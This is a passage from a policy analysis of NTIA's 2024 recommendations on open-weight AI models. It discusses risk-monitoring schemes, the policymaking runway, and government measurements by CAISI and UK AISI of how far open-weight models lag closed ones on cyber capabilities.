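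Venzke (2024), a lawyer at the ACLU, argues in *NTIA's Balanced Approach* that the recommendation was more than "wait and see" because it called for investment in staff, evidence and the ability to respond. He adds that the government can act against harmful uses in the meantime by enforcing civil rights law and passing privacy laws. This is a fair reading of NTIA's proposal, but it answers the critics only if the government builds that capacity and uses it before a developer publishes a dangerous model. Civil rights law can help someone rejected by a biased hiring tool but is not much use against an anonymous person with a virus.

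A stronger reply is that restriction may delay the wrong people. A well-funded criminal group can steal weights, buy access through an intermediary or use a comparable foreign model, while a small hospital's security team probably cannot. Commey expresses this as the chance that a group still has no adequate substitute after a given time:

*chance of still lacking a substitute = e^(−rate × years)*

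In the baseline, capable attackers find substitutes at a rate of 0.95 a year and ordinary defenders at 0.70. After one year, 39 percent of the attackers and 50 percent of the defenders would still have no substitute. Immediate publication would therefore give new access to a larger share of defenders than of capable attackers. These rates are illustrative, and the result reverses if defenders find substitutes faster than attackers do.

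The same formula also gives a reason for restriction. Amateurs without the money or contacts to find a substitute have a rate close to zero, so almost all of them would gain access from publication. The argument about delay is therefore strongest for states and organized criminals and weakest for the lone novice with an interest in biology, on whom the executive order's concern about weapons centered.

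*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) accepts that open weights have clear benefits and recommends carefully comparing the costs and benefits of each release. But it makes an exception for models capable of creating weapons of mass destruction, and calls releasing their weights irresponsible. NTIA's advice allows for such a limit but does not set one.

### Whether restriction would destroy the evidence

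NTIA had its own argument against acting early. It wrote that if the government prohibited the release of these models, researchers, regulators and companies would lose much of their opportunity to learn about them. The government would then have trouble finding out whether its restriction was justified. This corresponds to the year of waiting in the example above, when nobody learns anything.

The argument is convincing for some kinds of evidence. As the agency pointed out, laboratory tests cannot anticipate everything that millions of people will do with a model. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), who favor withholding some future models, concede in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* that people sometimes discover new abilities many months after a model's release, and that a large and varied group of outsiders is valuable for finding them.

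But studying how people use a published model requires publishing it first. That is acceptable for a model whose worst effects are modest, but it is a poor way to find out whether a model can help someone start a pandemic. Tests of closed models, which NTIA wanted to use as a leading indicator, could continue under a restriction. A restriction would mainly stop independent work by people whom the developer has not approved, and how much of that work is lost would depend on whether they could get access another way.

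### Controlled access for vetted users

Seger and colleagues argue that developers could provide many of the benefits of open weights without publishing them. They describe several methods:

- A developer can offer increasingly powerful versions through a programming interface, watch how people misuse each one and repair it before offering the next.
- Vetted researchers can download the weights and run them on their own hardware.
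- A special research interface can let trusted outsiders fine-tune a model without holding a copy.
- Independent auditors can test a model before release, as the Alignment Research Center did with GPT-4.

Seger and colleagues wrote in 2023 that existing models arguably did not yet pose the most extreme risks, so they did not disagree with NTIA about those models. They expected some later models to be too dangerous to publish, at least at first.

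Seger and colleagues discuss weaknesses in these methods. A vetted user can leak the weights. Meta's first LLaMA model leaked in early 2023, according to an article cited by NTIA. A developer can choose a friendly auditor or limit what researchers may do to protect its business. Staged release delays the benefits, and a careful developer can lose customers if its competitors do not stage their releases too. Seger and colleagues therefore want governments to consider mandatory audits and to set rules for who conducts them.

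Early access can also give defenders time to prepare, as Z.AI tried to do with GLM-5.3. In Commey's model, this works only if defenders have protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the developer publishes the weights. If defenders need three months on average and attackers find substitutes at the baseline rate, the chance of success is about 74 percent with a six-month head start but only 27 percent with one month. A short period of early access may do little but delay the release.

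NTIA did not examine controlled access as a separate option. It treated access for selected users mostly as a form of restriction, and elsewhere suggested "structured access for researchers" for cases where a model might be risky but too little was known. That description fits the agency's view of large open-weight models in general. NTIA could have asked how many of the benefits of openness such access would preserve and what drawbacks it would have, but it left that for later.

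Controlled access can probably preserve a large share of open weights' benefits for research and auditing, as long as someone other than the developer decides who gets in. It preserves much less of the benefit for competition, because a start-up with controlled access still depends on the developer. Seger and colleagues suggest democratic oversight of AI development as another way to spread control, but that would require new institutions, whereas a start-up can use open weights the day they are published. Controlled access is therefore a good substitute for open weights if the main loss from restriction is research, as NTIA's list of drawbacks implies, but a poor one if the main loss is independence from a few companies.

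## The monitoring scheme the report recommended

NTIA advised against restricting weights for now, on the understanding that the government would watch for danger. It proposed that officials collect evidence, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and act when a risk crossed one. They would do this separately for each risk, so a worrying result on cyberattacks would not by itself change the policy on biological weapons.

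### Collecting evidence

NTIA's *Recommendations* proposed audits mainly for closed models, although the report is about open-weight ones. The agency wanted the government to standardize testing methods and to encourage independent or government audits of certain closed models, or require them where appropriate and where the law allows, with priority for those more capable than the best open-weight models. The US AI Safety Institute already planned to test leading models before and after release. NTIA also wanted independent researchers to have access to some closed models.

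The government would set criteria for which models need testing before their developers publish the weights, and would make the test results public as far as possible. NTIA did not say what should happen after a bad result.

Officials would also do their own research and fund research by others. The agency pointed to the Department of Energy's plans to study AI with its supercomputers, and suggested giving outside researchers grants and free computing time. It wanted this work to cover the law, privacy and human behavior as well as the models.

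The results would go into a portfolio of risks, including unlikely ones. Each risk would have one or more leading indicators, a threshold for each, and responses that officials had worked out beforehand. An indicator could be technical, such as an AI agent's ability to act on the world outside its own software. It could also be social, such as how widely people use a system, or how easily they can buy a material that becomes dangerous in combination with AI.

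### Why closed models give the early warning

A leading indicator is a measurement used to anticipate a risk or capability in open-weight models. NTIA's main leading indicator was what the best closed models can do. NTIA also suggested comparing how fast open and closed models improve on complex tasks, to see when an open-weight model is about to catch up.

The economic reasoning behind this appears in a paper from the previous year. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe a model's performance as the product of two conversions:

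*money → computing operations → performance*

Better chips provide more compute per dollar, and better algorithms get more performance from the same compute. Developers can therefore reach a given level of performance for less money, or get more performance from the same budget. For example, training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

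As an invented example, suppose a dangerous ability costs $1 billion to train today and the cost halves every year. A company with $1 billion to spend can train it now, and one with $125 million can train it in three years. By then the richer company has probably moved on to something new, so officials who watch the biggest spenders can see what everyone else will be able to build later.

This reasoning is based on who spends the most and doesn't account for who publishes their weights. It provides a warning about open-weight models only as long as the biggest spenders keep their weights private, and Pilz and colleagues point out that these spenders may release them instead.

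A smaller developer can also lead the field in one area. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Moonshot AI's open-weight Kimi K2.5 set the state of the art in searching and browsing the web when it came out in January 2026. Nobody could have learned of that ability from a better closed model.

Biological design tools are a more serious gap in the scheme. CSET told NTIA that most of them are open models from academic laboratories, so there may be no closed version to monitor. Officials who test closed models might also miss a new technique that suddenly makes an old open-weight model more dangerous.

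### The policymaking runway

NTIA used the term "policymaking runway" for the time between a capability appearing in leading closed models and appearing in open-weight ones. Since nobody can recall published weights, a restriction works best if it takes effect before open-weight models gain the capability.

The government has to act within that time. Suppose the runway is 12 months. Auditors take three months to find a dangerous ability in a closed model, officials take another three to agree that it crosses a threshold, and the agency takes nine to write a rule and bring it into force. The rule takes effect after 15 months, three months too late. If officials had drafted it in advance and cut the last stage to three months, it would have taken effect three months early. This is the practical reason for keeping responses ready in the portfolio.

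The example is not too pessimistic. NTIA's *Risks and Benefits of Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* cites commenters whose estimates of the gap ranged from about six months to a year and a half, and others who thought nobody could estimate it.

How to use the time is also disputed. Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls much the same gap an "adaptation buffer" and wants governments to use it mainly to build defenses. She argues that as these costs fall, a rule meant to keep a fixed ability away from everybody has to cover more people every year, as if the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking until anyone with a large enough plot of land came under suspicion. She suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and helping the operators of critical infrastructure improve their security.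 She still favors short delays before open releases, because they lengthen the buffer.

Pilz and colleagues also want society to prepare, but they expect that some abilities may favor attackers so heavily that better defenses will not be enough. They want governments to develop ways to restrict the spread of those abilities beforehand. Toner concedes that the buffer may be too short if AI advances very quickly or the defenses are very hard to build.

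NTIA's scheme allows both approaches. One clear advantage of defenses under the scheme is that they remain useful if the government misjudges how much time it has.

### Benchmarks and staff

NTIA suggested starting with numerical measures, such as the amount of computation used in training, to decide which models deserve attention, then looking further. Its list of ten factors includes how hard it would be to reproduce a model's training data, whether the model can do things nobody trained it to do, and whether it handles genetic or biometric data as well as text. The agency did not rank the factors and wrote that their importance would vary with the situation, so two offices could apply the list to the same model and disagree about whether to monitor it.

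The scheme also depends on people who can interpret the results. Besides technical specialists, the agency wanted social scientists, policy analysts and lawyers who know about free speech, copyright, privacy and civil rights. It asked the government to continue the hiring drive begun under Biden's executive order.

### Acting on the evidence

The strictest response NTIA described is to bar all public access to a model, including access through a programming interface. A milder one is to forbid publication of the weights but let people use the model on the developer's service. The government could also require a license before release or order hosting platforms not to carry restricted weights.

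But the agency expected that in many cases the most effective measures would not involve model weights. If a model helps people make dangerous objects, officials could control the physical materials. They could also limit access to datasets about chemical or biological weapons, or fund support for victims of AI-generated abuse. NTIA told officials to consider, for each risk, whether such a measure would work better than restricting the model.

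### The worked example

NTIA's *Appendix* applies the scheme to the risk that someone inside the United States makes and uses a weapon because AI lets more people make one, in smaller teams and with less coordination. The case does not cover skilled scientists who design new and more potent weapons.

The agency wrote that the example is meant to show how a decision might work "rather than suggest specific mitigation strategies and thresholds", and that subject-matter experts should maintain the real cases.

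The scheme's two indicators are how much training a person needs to make the weapon with a model's help and where that person can get the materials. A model could change either one by explaining a difficult step to a beginner or finding a way to use materials that are easier to buy. Evaluators would begin by red-teaming the best open and closed models.

Each combination of the two leads to one or more possible responses:

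- "Weights" means restricting open weights, and access to closed models, for specific classes of models.
- "Materials" means restricting access to specific materials.
- "Fine-tuning" means security controls on the services through which customers fine-tune closed models, for certain kinds of data, such as biological or chemical data.
- "Nothing" means that the government does not intervene.

| Source of the materials | Average person | Bachelor's degree or hobbyist | Master's degree | Doctorate |
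|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local store or internet search | Weights, materials or fine-tuning | Weights, materials or fine-tuning | Weights, materials or fine-tuning | Materials or fine-tuning |
| Specialty supplier, no legal restrictions | Weights, materials or fine-tuning | Weights, materials or fine-tuning | Weights or materials | Materials |
| Specialty supplier, light regulation | Weights, materials or fine-tuning | Weights, materials or fine-tuning | Weights or materials | Nothing |
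| Specialty supplier, heavy regulation | Weights | Weights | Nothing | Nothing |

The degrees are in a field relevant to the weapon. In the one cell it worked through, NTIA said that if a person with a specialized master's degree can use a language model to make a weapon from materials that a specialty supplier sells without legal restrictions, the government should consider restricting either the models or the materials.

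If the materials stay the same but the model is less helpful, so that only someone with a doctorate could succeed, restricting weights comes off the list and only control of the materials remains. If the model is more helpful, so that a hobbyist could succeed, restricting weights stays on the list and controls on fine-tuning are added.

The change is sharper when the law already regulates the materials lightly, for instance by tracking purchases. The government takes no further action while making the weapon requires a doctorate, but officials may restrict model weights or materials once a new model lowers the requirement to a master's degree.

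Changing the controls on materials can have as large an effect. In the agency's own case, tracking purchases would not change the options. But if the government licensed both buyers and sellers, the response would change to "nothing", so officials could deal with the problem without restricting any model. Licensing is no longer enough once a hobbyist can make the weapon despite it. The only response in the table is then to restrict weights and access to models, presumably because the materials are already tightly controlled.

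The report advised against restricting weights, yet restriction appears in 11 of the 16 cells. In nine of those 11, the agency in charge could choose something else or recommend none of the options.

Some of the entries are hard to defend. In the most dangerous cell, where an average person can make the weapon with materials from a local store, an official could choose to control only the fine-tuning of closed models, which would do nothing about open weights. Yet if the same person needed heavily regulated materials, which is less dangerous, the only option in the table would be to restrict the weights. NTIA gave no reasons for individual cells, and since the table was an illustration, this pattern is probably accidental.

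### What the table leaves out

Although the risk in the example includes smaller teams and easier coordination, neither indicator measures them. A person's degree also says little about money, equipment or time. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* proposes describing a potential attacker by six attributes:

- technical sophistication
- prior knowledge of the field
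- organizational capacity
- operational infrastructure
- financial capacity
- time horizon

Some companies' safety policies set thresholds much like those in the appendix. Anthropic refers to people with undergraduate science degrees, and Microsoft to experts with a PhD. The developer Magic is more specific about cyberattacks, describing a talented computer science undergraduate who works for three months and spends $1 million on computing power.

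The table also records success only as yes or no. In the laboratory trial described earlier, about 5 percent of the novices with AI completed the core tasks. An official would need to know whether that is enough to say that novices "can" do the work, and how many would have succeeded without AI. Experts are instructed to consider the "additional assistance" a model gives, but the table has no place to record it.

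The table's most important omission is timing. The same cell applies whether evaluators find the ability in a closed model, when restricting the weights could still work, or in an open-weight model that thousands of people have already downloaded. An official who used only the table could restrict the weights in the second case, when it would be too late to work.

### Thresholds, deadlines and powers

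NTIA gave no numerical threshold for any risk. If someone did set one, crossing it would only require officials to consider intervening. NTIA's *FACT SHEET* (2024) describes the thresholds as signaling "a potential change in policy".

NTIA had no agreed threshold to adopt. A week before it published its report, *Beyond Open vs. Closed* (Bateman, Baer and colleagues, 2024) listed tripwires and risk tolerances among the questions that still needed research and debate. Its 18 co-authors, who came from AI companies, universities and civil society, agreed that whether to release a model depends on how much risk and uncertainty decision-makers will accept, which is a value judgment. Testing alone therefore could not have set the threshold, but NTIA could have said who should set it and by when.

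NTIA neither named an agency to run the scheme nor set a timeline for reevaluating it. Most of the recommendations are addressed to "the government", and the appendix leaves the choice to whichever agency is responsible for the risk. A biological threat could plausibly fall to health, homeland security or trade officials. The lack of a timeline is strange because the scheme works only if officials act before their lead time runs out, and NTIA cited planning methods elsewhere in the report that include "timelines for reevaluation".

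The legal basis was also unsettled. NTIA suggested that restrictions might rest on existing laws such as the Export Administration Act, or on a new act of Congress, but did not give details. In a note, it said that a restriction based on something other than expression, such as a model's demonstrated ability to evade human control, would face fewer legal challenges. Courts would still have to decide which restrictions affect speech. If officials started working on these questions only after finding a dangerous ability, they could use up all the available time before they had the power to act.

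NTIA acknowledged that the government also lacked the capacity for much of this work. In *Policy Approaches*, the agency expected monitoring across so many fields to require significant investment, but it did not estimate the cost. The advice to leave weights unrestricted took effect at once, although the protection meant to accompany it did not yet exist.

Better staff and more money would not fully solve the problem, because tests can miss dangerous abilities. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* finds that governments still have no clear mechanism for turning concern about open-weight releases into restrictions. It also quotes David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, who told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". That month, Anthropic acknowledged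 that even after extensive tests it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 could help moderately resourced state programs develop weapons of mass destruction. Under NTIA's scheme, developers may publish weights until the evidence crosses a threshold, so any dangerous ability that the tests miss would be released with the weights.

### No indicator for market concentration

The scheme contains no indicator for market concentration. NTIA did not suggest tracking market shares, prices, the number of companies able to train advanced models, or who owns the computing power they need. Its closest proposal, in *Policy Approaches*, was to follow "key indicators in the economic and social systems" around AI, but it named none. One of its ten factors, the number of people and organizations that use a model, could reveal dependence on one model, but the agency proposed it for deciding which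 models to monitor.

NTIA defined leading indicators to include benefits as well as risks, and wrote that officials should consider benefit indicators "when risk-benefit calculations are important". But it gave no example of a benefit indicator, and the appendix table has no entry for the harms of a restriction. An official weighing a ban would have measurements of the danger but only general arguments about competition.

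Adding a row for concentration to the portfolio would not easily fix this, because the portfolio lists risks that might come from future open-weight models and ways to reduce them. Concentration could get worse because developers stop publishing weights, and the response might then have to be a subsidy for open models, shared computing power or action against a dominant firm. NTIA did recommend subsidies, but it did not tie them to the thresholds, so no measurement would ever trigger them.

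NTIA did ask for one measurement that would be useful here, the runway between the release of a closed model and the arrival of a free equivalent. A longer runway gives officials more time to prepare for misuse, but it also gives companies with closed models more time in which they can charge more or refuse to serve rivals. An increase from six months to three years would relieve someone worried about weapons but alarm someone worried about concentration. NTIA proposed tracking the runway only to measure how quickly policymakers would have to act.

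## How far the monitoring has been carried out

The runway, meaning how far open-weight models trail closed ones, has received more attention than anything else NTIA asked for. Since 2024, two governments and several private researchers have measured it, and most of their recent figures fall between three and eight months. But neither government states in its published tests which result would lead to which response. In June 2026, the White House reportedly told its own testers to stop publishing temporarily.

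### From estimates to measurements

The estimates NTIA collected in 2024 of the gap between open and closed models were rough. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, compared benchmark scores and put the gap at about 18 months. Unlearn.AI, a company, used human ratings of the models to estimate 6 to 12 months, and longer for specialized uses. Stability AI, which publishes open-weight image generators, said the gap was closing fast. By its count, an open model took about 28 months to approach OpenAI's GPT-2, but Llama 2 70B took eight months to rival GPT-3.5.

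Stability AI's figure of 28 months is a poor starting point because GPT-2 was not a closed model for most of that time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions that OpenAI published GPT-2's weights in 2019. Stability AI's other figures, eight and ten months, both concern GPT-3.5, so they cannot show a trend.

The gap has not widened much, partly because Chinese companies began publishing strong models. Some experts had sensible reasons to expect it to grow. Withers (2024), writing for the think tank CNAS in *Response to NTIA Request for Comment*, pointed to rising training costs, secrecy about methods and a shortage of good data. Mistral had just withheld the weights of its best model, and its chief executive had asked for patience because the company had only 1,500 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

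Later studies mostly calculate the lag in the way that yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, sets out:

*lag = release date of the open-weight model − release date of the first closed model that scored at least as high*

The research organization Epoch AI found in October 2025 that open-weight models lagged closed ones by an average of three months on its index of general capability. Its next measurement, in May 2026, put the average lag since January at four months. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimated more cautiously in February that the leading closed models were less than a year ahead on prominent benchmarks.

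The newest figures are from December 3, 2026. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) found that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind.

In June, *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) had already derived that date by extending a straight line through the lags on one popular index until it reached zero. Dborin, who founded the AI company Doubleword, did not take the result seriously. When he repeated the exercise on 18 benchmarks, the average lag had stayed almost flat at just under five months. Officials who had planned around the single index would have expected to have no time left to prepare by now.

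### The British study of hacking ability

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which tests advanced models for the British government, has made the most detailed government measurement of how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier. In July 2026, its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag in cyber capabilities at four to seven months. The institute had measured a lag of six to ten months in internal tests of models released between January and September 2025.

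It gave the models five attempts at each of 70 separate tasks in areas such as reverse engineering and cryptography. The tasks ranged from ones a technically minded beginner could do to ones that usually require ten years' experience. Z.AI's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well at every level of difficulty as the best closed models from four months earlier.

The institute also tested how well the models could attack simulated company networks. One of these, "The Last Ones", requires an attacker to complete 32 steps across about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On this network, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model almost seven months older.

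AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks. A model that gets stuck may lack the hacking skill for the next step, or it may be bad at sustaining a long plan. The networks also have no defenders, so the results show little about attacks on a well-protected company. But AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open-weight models, and says it probably underestimated them slightly.

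### Why one model can have several lags

GLM-5.2 shows how much the answer depends on the test. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that replaced the US AI Safety Institute, also evaluated it. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) gives separate results for hacking and for overall ability:

| Test of GLM-5.2 | Closed model it matched | Approximate lag |
|---|---|---|
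| General index used by yaroslavvb | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| Separate hacking tasks, UK AISI | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Hacking benchmarks, CAISI | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Overall ability, CAISI | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| Simulated networks, UK AISI | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

The British tests suggest that the lag tends to be longer on long tasks than on short ones. The measured lag also depends on the choice of benchmark, because developers can pick tests that suit their model or train on material that resembles the questions. DeepSeek's own results put its V4 Pro about two months behind the best American models. CAISI (2026), which chose its benchmarks before seeing any results and included two that developers could not have trained on, put the lag at eight months.

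Easy tests can completely hide an open-weight model's lag. On a set of advanced high school mathematics problems, the open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 97.8 percent and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 95.0 percent. On an unpublished test in which models rewrite programs in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7 percent and Mythos Preview scored 80.1 percent.

The measured delay for open-weight models also depends on when the count starts. *SoK* (2026), a survey of AI in software security research, counts from the first AI system to reach a given standard of real work, even if only a laboratory or its partners could use it. By this measure, open-weight models took at most 10 to 14 months to start finding and confirming software flaws at that standard. The survey also notes that benchmarks suggest a delay of about eight months.

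A lag can also be measured only after open-weight models have caught up. When UK AISI published its study, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had just made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability the institute had ever recorded, and it warned that its results could not predict whether open-weight models would match them. Within months, GLM-5.3 had come close to Mythos Preview in Anthropic's tests, described earlier. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's October 2026 analysis for Epoch AI, bases its estimate on a comparison of GLM-5.3 with the leading closed models. That lag is a little longer than most of the British figures, but Epoch AI used different tests, so it is not good evidence that the gap has widened again.

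The lag also does not predict when an attack will happen. Commey distinguishes between the gap between two release dates, the time a particular attacker needs to find a substitute, and the time until somebody carries out an attack or installs a defense. A government could measure the gap between release dates perfectly and still not know how long a hospital has to update its software.

Even so, the figures count against a policy that relies on writing rules in time. The earlier example allowed 15 months for a working restriction, or nine with a rule drafted in advance, and every lag in the table is shorter than nine months. Officials could learn of an ability earlier, and so gain time, by testing closed models before release. They could also use the runway mainly to prepare defenses, which is how UK AISI describes its purpose.

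None of these studies measures a runway for biological weapons. UK AISI says its hacking results cannot support conclusions about other abilities. CAISI's biology test of GLM-5.2 measured how readily the model answered sensitive questions but did not check whether the answers were right. The studies also leave out image generators.

### What CAISI has tested

CAISI has much of the access to closed models that NTIA wanted. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that in May 2026 CAISI announced testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated its older ones with Anthropic and OpenAI. The agreements provide for tests before release.

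CAISI's best-known public reports on open-weight models are about Chinese ones. In September 2025 it compared DeepSeek's models with American ones on performance, cost, security and adoption, and found them behind on all four. That November, it tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking on hacking, software engineering, science and mathematics. The model was the most capable Chinese one up to then, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1.

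The evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro in spring 2026 explains the method best. CAISI borrowed it from school testing, where statisticians estimate each student's ability and each question's difficulty from the pattern of right and wrong answers. Here the models are the students:

*chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))*

CAISI then converts ability into points on a scale where every 400 additional points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that DeepSeek's model has an even chance of solving, Opus 4.6 would therefore succeed about 76 percent of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93 percent. CAISI put the lag at eight months because DeepSeek's model performed much like GPT-5, which was released about eight months earlier.

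The report on GLM-5.2 gives these scores, in percent:

| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| Repairing real software | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| Rewriting programs in another language | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| Hacking puzzles | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| Building attacks on Chrome's JavaScript engine | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

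CAISI ran the closed models with their outer safeguards off, so the table compares the models' abilities rather than how readily they comply with requests. In separate tests with the usual safeguards on, GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious questions about hacking but never refused to build an attack when the request was framed as a technical task. It answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models did.

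These tests are too mild for judging the risk of open weights, because CAISI did not remove GLM-5.2's safeguards or fine-tune the model for harm. A government tester that wants to know the worst an open-weight model can do should test it at least as aggressively as OpenAI tested gpt-oss.

### Kimi K3, tested before its weights were due

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) is the closest anyone has come to carrying out NTIA's plan. Moonshot AI had released Kimi K3 as a service on July 16, 2026 and planned to publish the weights by July 27. The two institutes published their joint results on July 23, when the company could still have withheld the weights.

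They found that Kimi K3 was better at hacking than GLM-5.2 but well short of the best American models. On the Chrome benchmark, Kimi K3 scored 32 percent and GLM-5.2 scored 24. CAISI's own report had put GLM-5.2 at 21.4 percent, so small differences between such scores mean little. The leading American models averaged 76.2 percent, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin on cyber*. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result, running arbitrary code on the target, while the best models did so on about half of the 41 flaws.

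Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average in the 32-step attack "The Last Ones", compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that it could attack small, poorly defended company networks on its own if someone told it to and gave it initial access. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

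The institutes had to limit their tests because of how Moonshot AI hosted the model. MeriTalk's *NIST seeks industry to host AI models for national security reviews* reports that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent agency, asked companies whether they could host open-weight models for it. The largest models need a great deal of hardware, so a shortage of computers could delay tests by weeks when there is little time to test them.

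### Are the evaluations fair?

CAISI's reports are easy to distrust because the agency has a political reason to find a large gap. It answers to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. When NIST announced the DeepSeek results, he said they showed that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted".

Outside results support some of CAISI's findings. UK AISI, using its own tasks, also found GLM-5.2 about level with Opus 4.6 on hacking. But the eight-month lag that CAISI reported for DeepSeek V4 Pro is twice the average that Epoch AI reported later that month. CAISI's harder tests probably explain part of the difference. The test on rewriting programs is private, which keeps developers from training on its questions, but outsiders therefore cannot easily check the score or this explanation.

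A more basic problem is that CAISI's figure for DeepSeek compares the best Chinese models with the best American ones, whereas NTIA wanted to know how far open-weight models trail closed ones. A strong open-weight model from Amazon would narrow the gap NTIA asked about but leave CAISI's unchanged, and a strong closed model from a Chinese company would do the reverse. The two gaps are similar for now because Chinese companies publish many of the best open-weight models, but they would diverge if those companies stopped.

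### The reported order to stop publishing

On June 9, 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Trump administration officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government carried out a new executive order on AI. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* noted that the newspaper relied on unnamed sources. Gizmodo also described a fight inside the White House over who should review the most powerful models and how much of that work the public should see.

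Three weeks later, Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, and the head of the White House science office, Michael Kratsios, asking that CAISI resume publishing (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The letter cites the newspaper's report, so it does not independently confirm the order (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). In it, Budd defends CAISI's public work partly on the ground that it shows how Chinese models compare with American ones.

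CAISI has since published reports on two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. The GLM-5.2 report is dated July 8 but includes a share price from July 17, so it probably appeared later than its date. The Kimi K3 report followed on July 23. Either the pause lasted only a few weeks or it never covered Chinese models. CAISI does not seem to have published a similar report on GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3.1 Pro.

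Most of CAISI's work was unpublished even before June. It said in May that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, the Miami Herald reported, far more than it had made public. Its ratings of American closed models are the leading indicator that NTIA's plan most needed, but the public sees them largely in the comparison columns of its reports on Chinese models.

Details of how a model broke into a system could help criminals, and the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, accepts that the government should keep some of them classified. But Cato also warns that when officials approve or block a model in secret, people may suspect that the company's political connections influenced the decision. The administration planned to keep even its August framework for reviewing advanced models unpublished, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

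In July, UK AISI published a lag in months and an average number of steps completed, without describing how the attacks worked. Neither figure gives attackers instructions. CAISI could publish the same figures for every model it tests and withhold the dangerous details.

Withholding the results especially weakens NTIA's approach, which makes any restriction depend on evidence. Supporters of a restriction cannot cite secret evidence, and developers cannot challenge it. Researchers outside government can produce some public evidence by testing published weights themselves, but they need the developer's cooperation to test a closed model before its release or to switch off its safeguards.

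### Results without thresholds

NTIA wanted the monitoring to specify results that would make officials consider acting, but neither UK AISI's study of the runway nor CAISI's reports on DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 specify any. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on providers of models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, but that threshold measures how much computing went into a model, not what the model can do.

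The two governments had no agreed threshold for acting on Kimi K3's test results. Suppose they had agreed beforehand to warn the operators of small networks once a model due for open release completed "The Last Ones" in one attempt out of ten, and to ask its developer for a delay at five out of ten. Kimi K3 would have triggered the warning but not the request. Without such a threshold, officials could call the same result reassuring, because the best closed models succeeded in six or seven attempts, or alarming, because a free model would soon be able to break into someone else's network.

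The example also shows why crossing a threshold should lead to more than restrictions on weights. Moonshot AI is Chinese, so neither the British nor the US government could have ordered it to keep Kimi K3 closed. But they could have helped likely victims during the four days before the planned release and the weeks before most criminals learned to use the model.

UK AISI's tasks would make it fairly easy to set more precise thresholds. They come in four levels, from technical non-expert to expert, much like the levels of education in NTIA's weapon example. Officials could decide on a response for each level before the next model arrives. The remaining work is mostly political, because someone has to decide how much risk to accept.

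### Nobody tracks concentration this closely

No measurement of market concentration is nearly as detailed or frequent as these tests. The competition authorities' reviews described earlier were occasional, whereas CAISI and UK AISI were set up to test models. The Centre for Future Generations found few specific studies of the economic effects of advanced open-weight models, so it used download counts instead. In July 2025, five of the ten most downloaded text models on Hugging Face were general-purpose advanced models less than a year old. Downloads show that people are trying these models, but not whether anyone has stopped paying for a closed one.

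The testers have also gathered some useful market data. At advertised prices, a full-length run on a simulated network in UK AISI's tests cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. CAISI found DeepSeek's model cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on five of seven benchmarks. It also reported that Z.AI had revenue of $105 million in 2025 and a market value of about $65 billion by July 2026.

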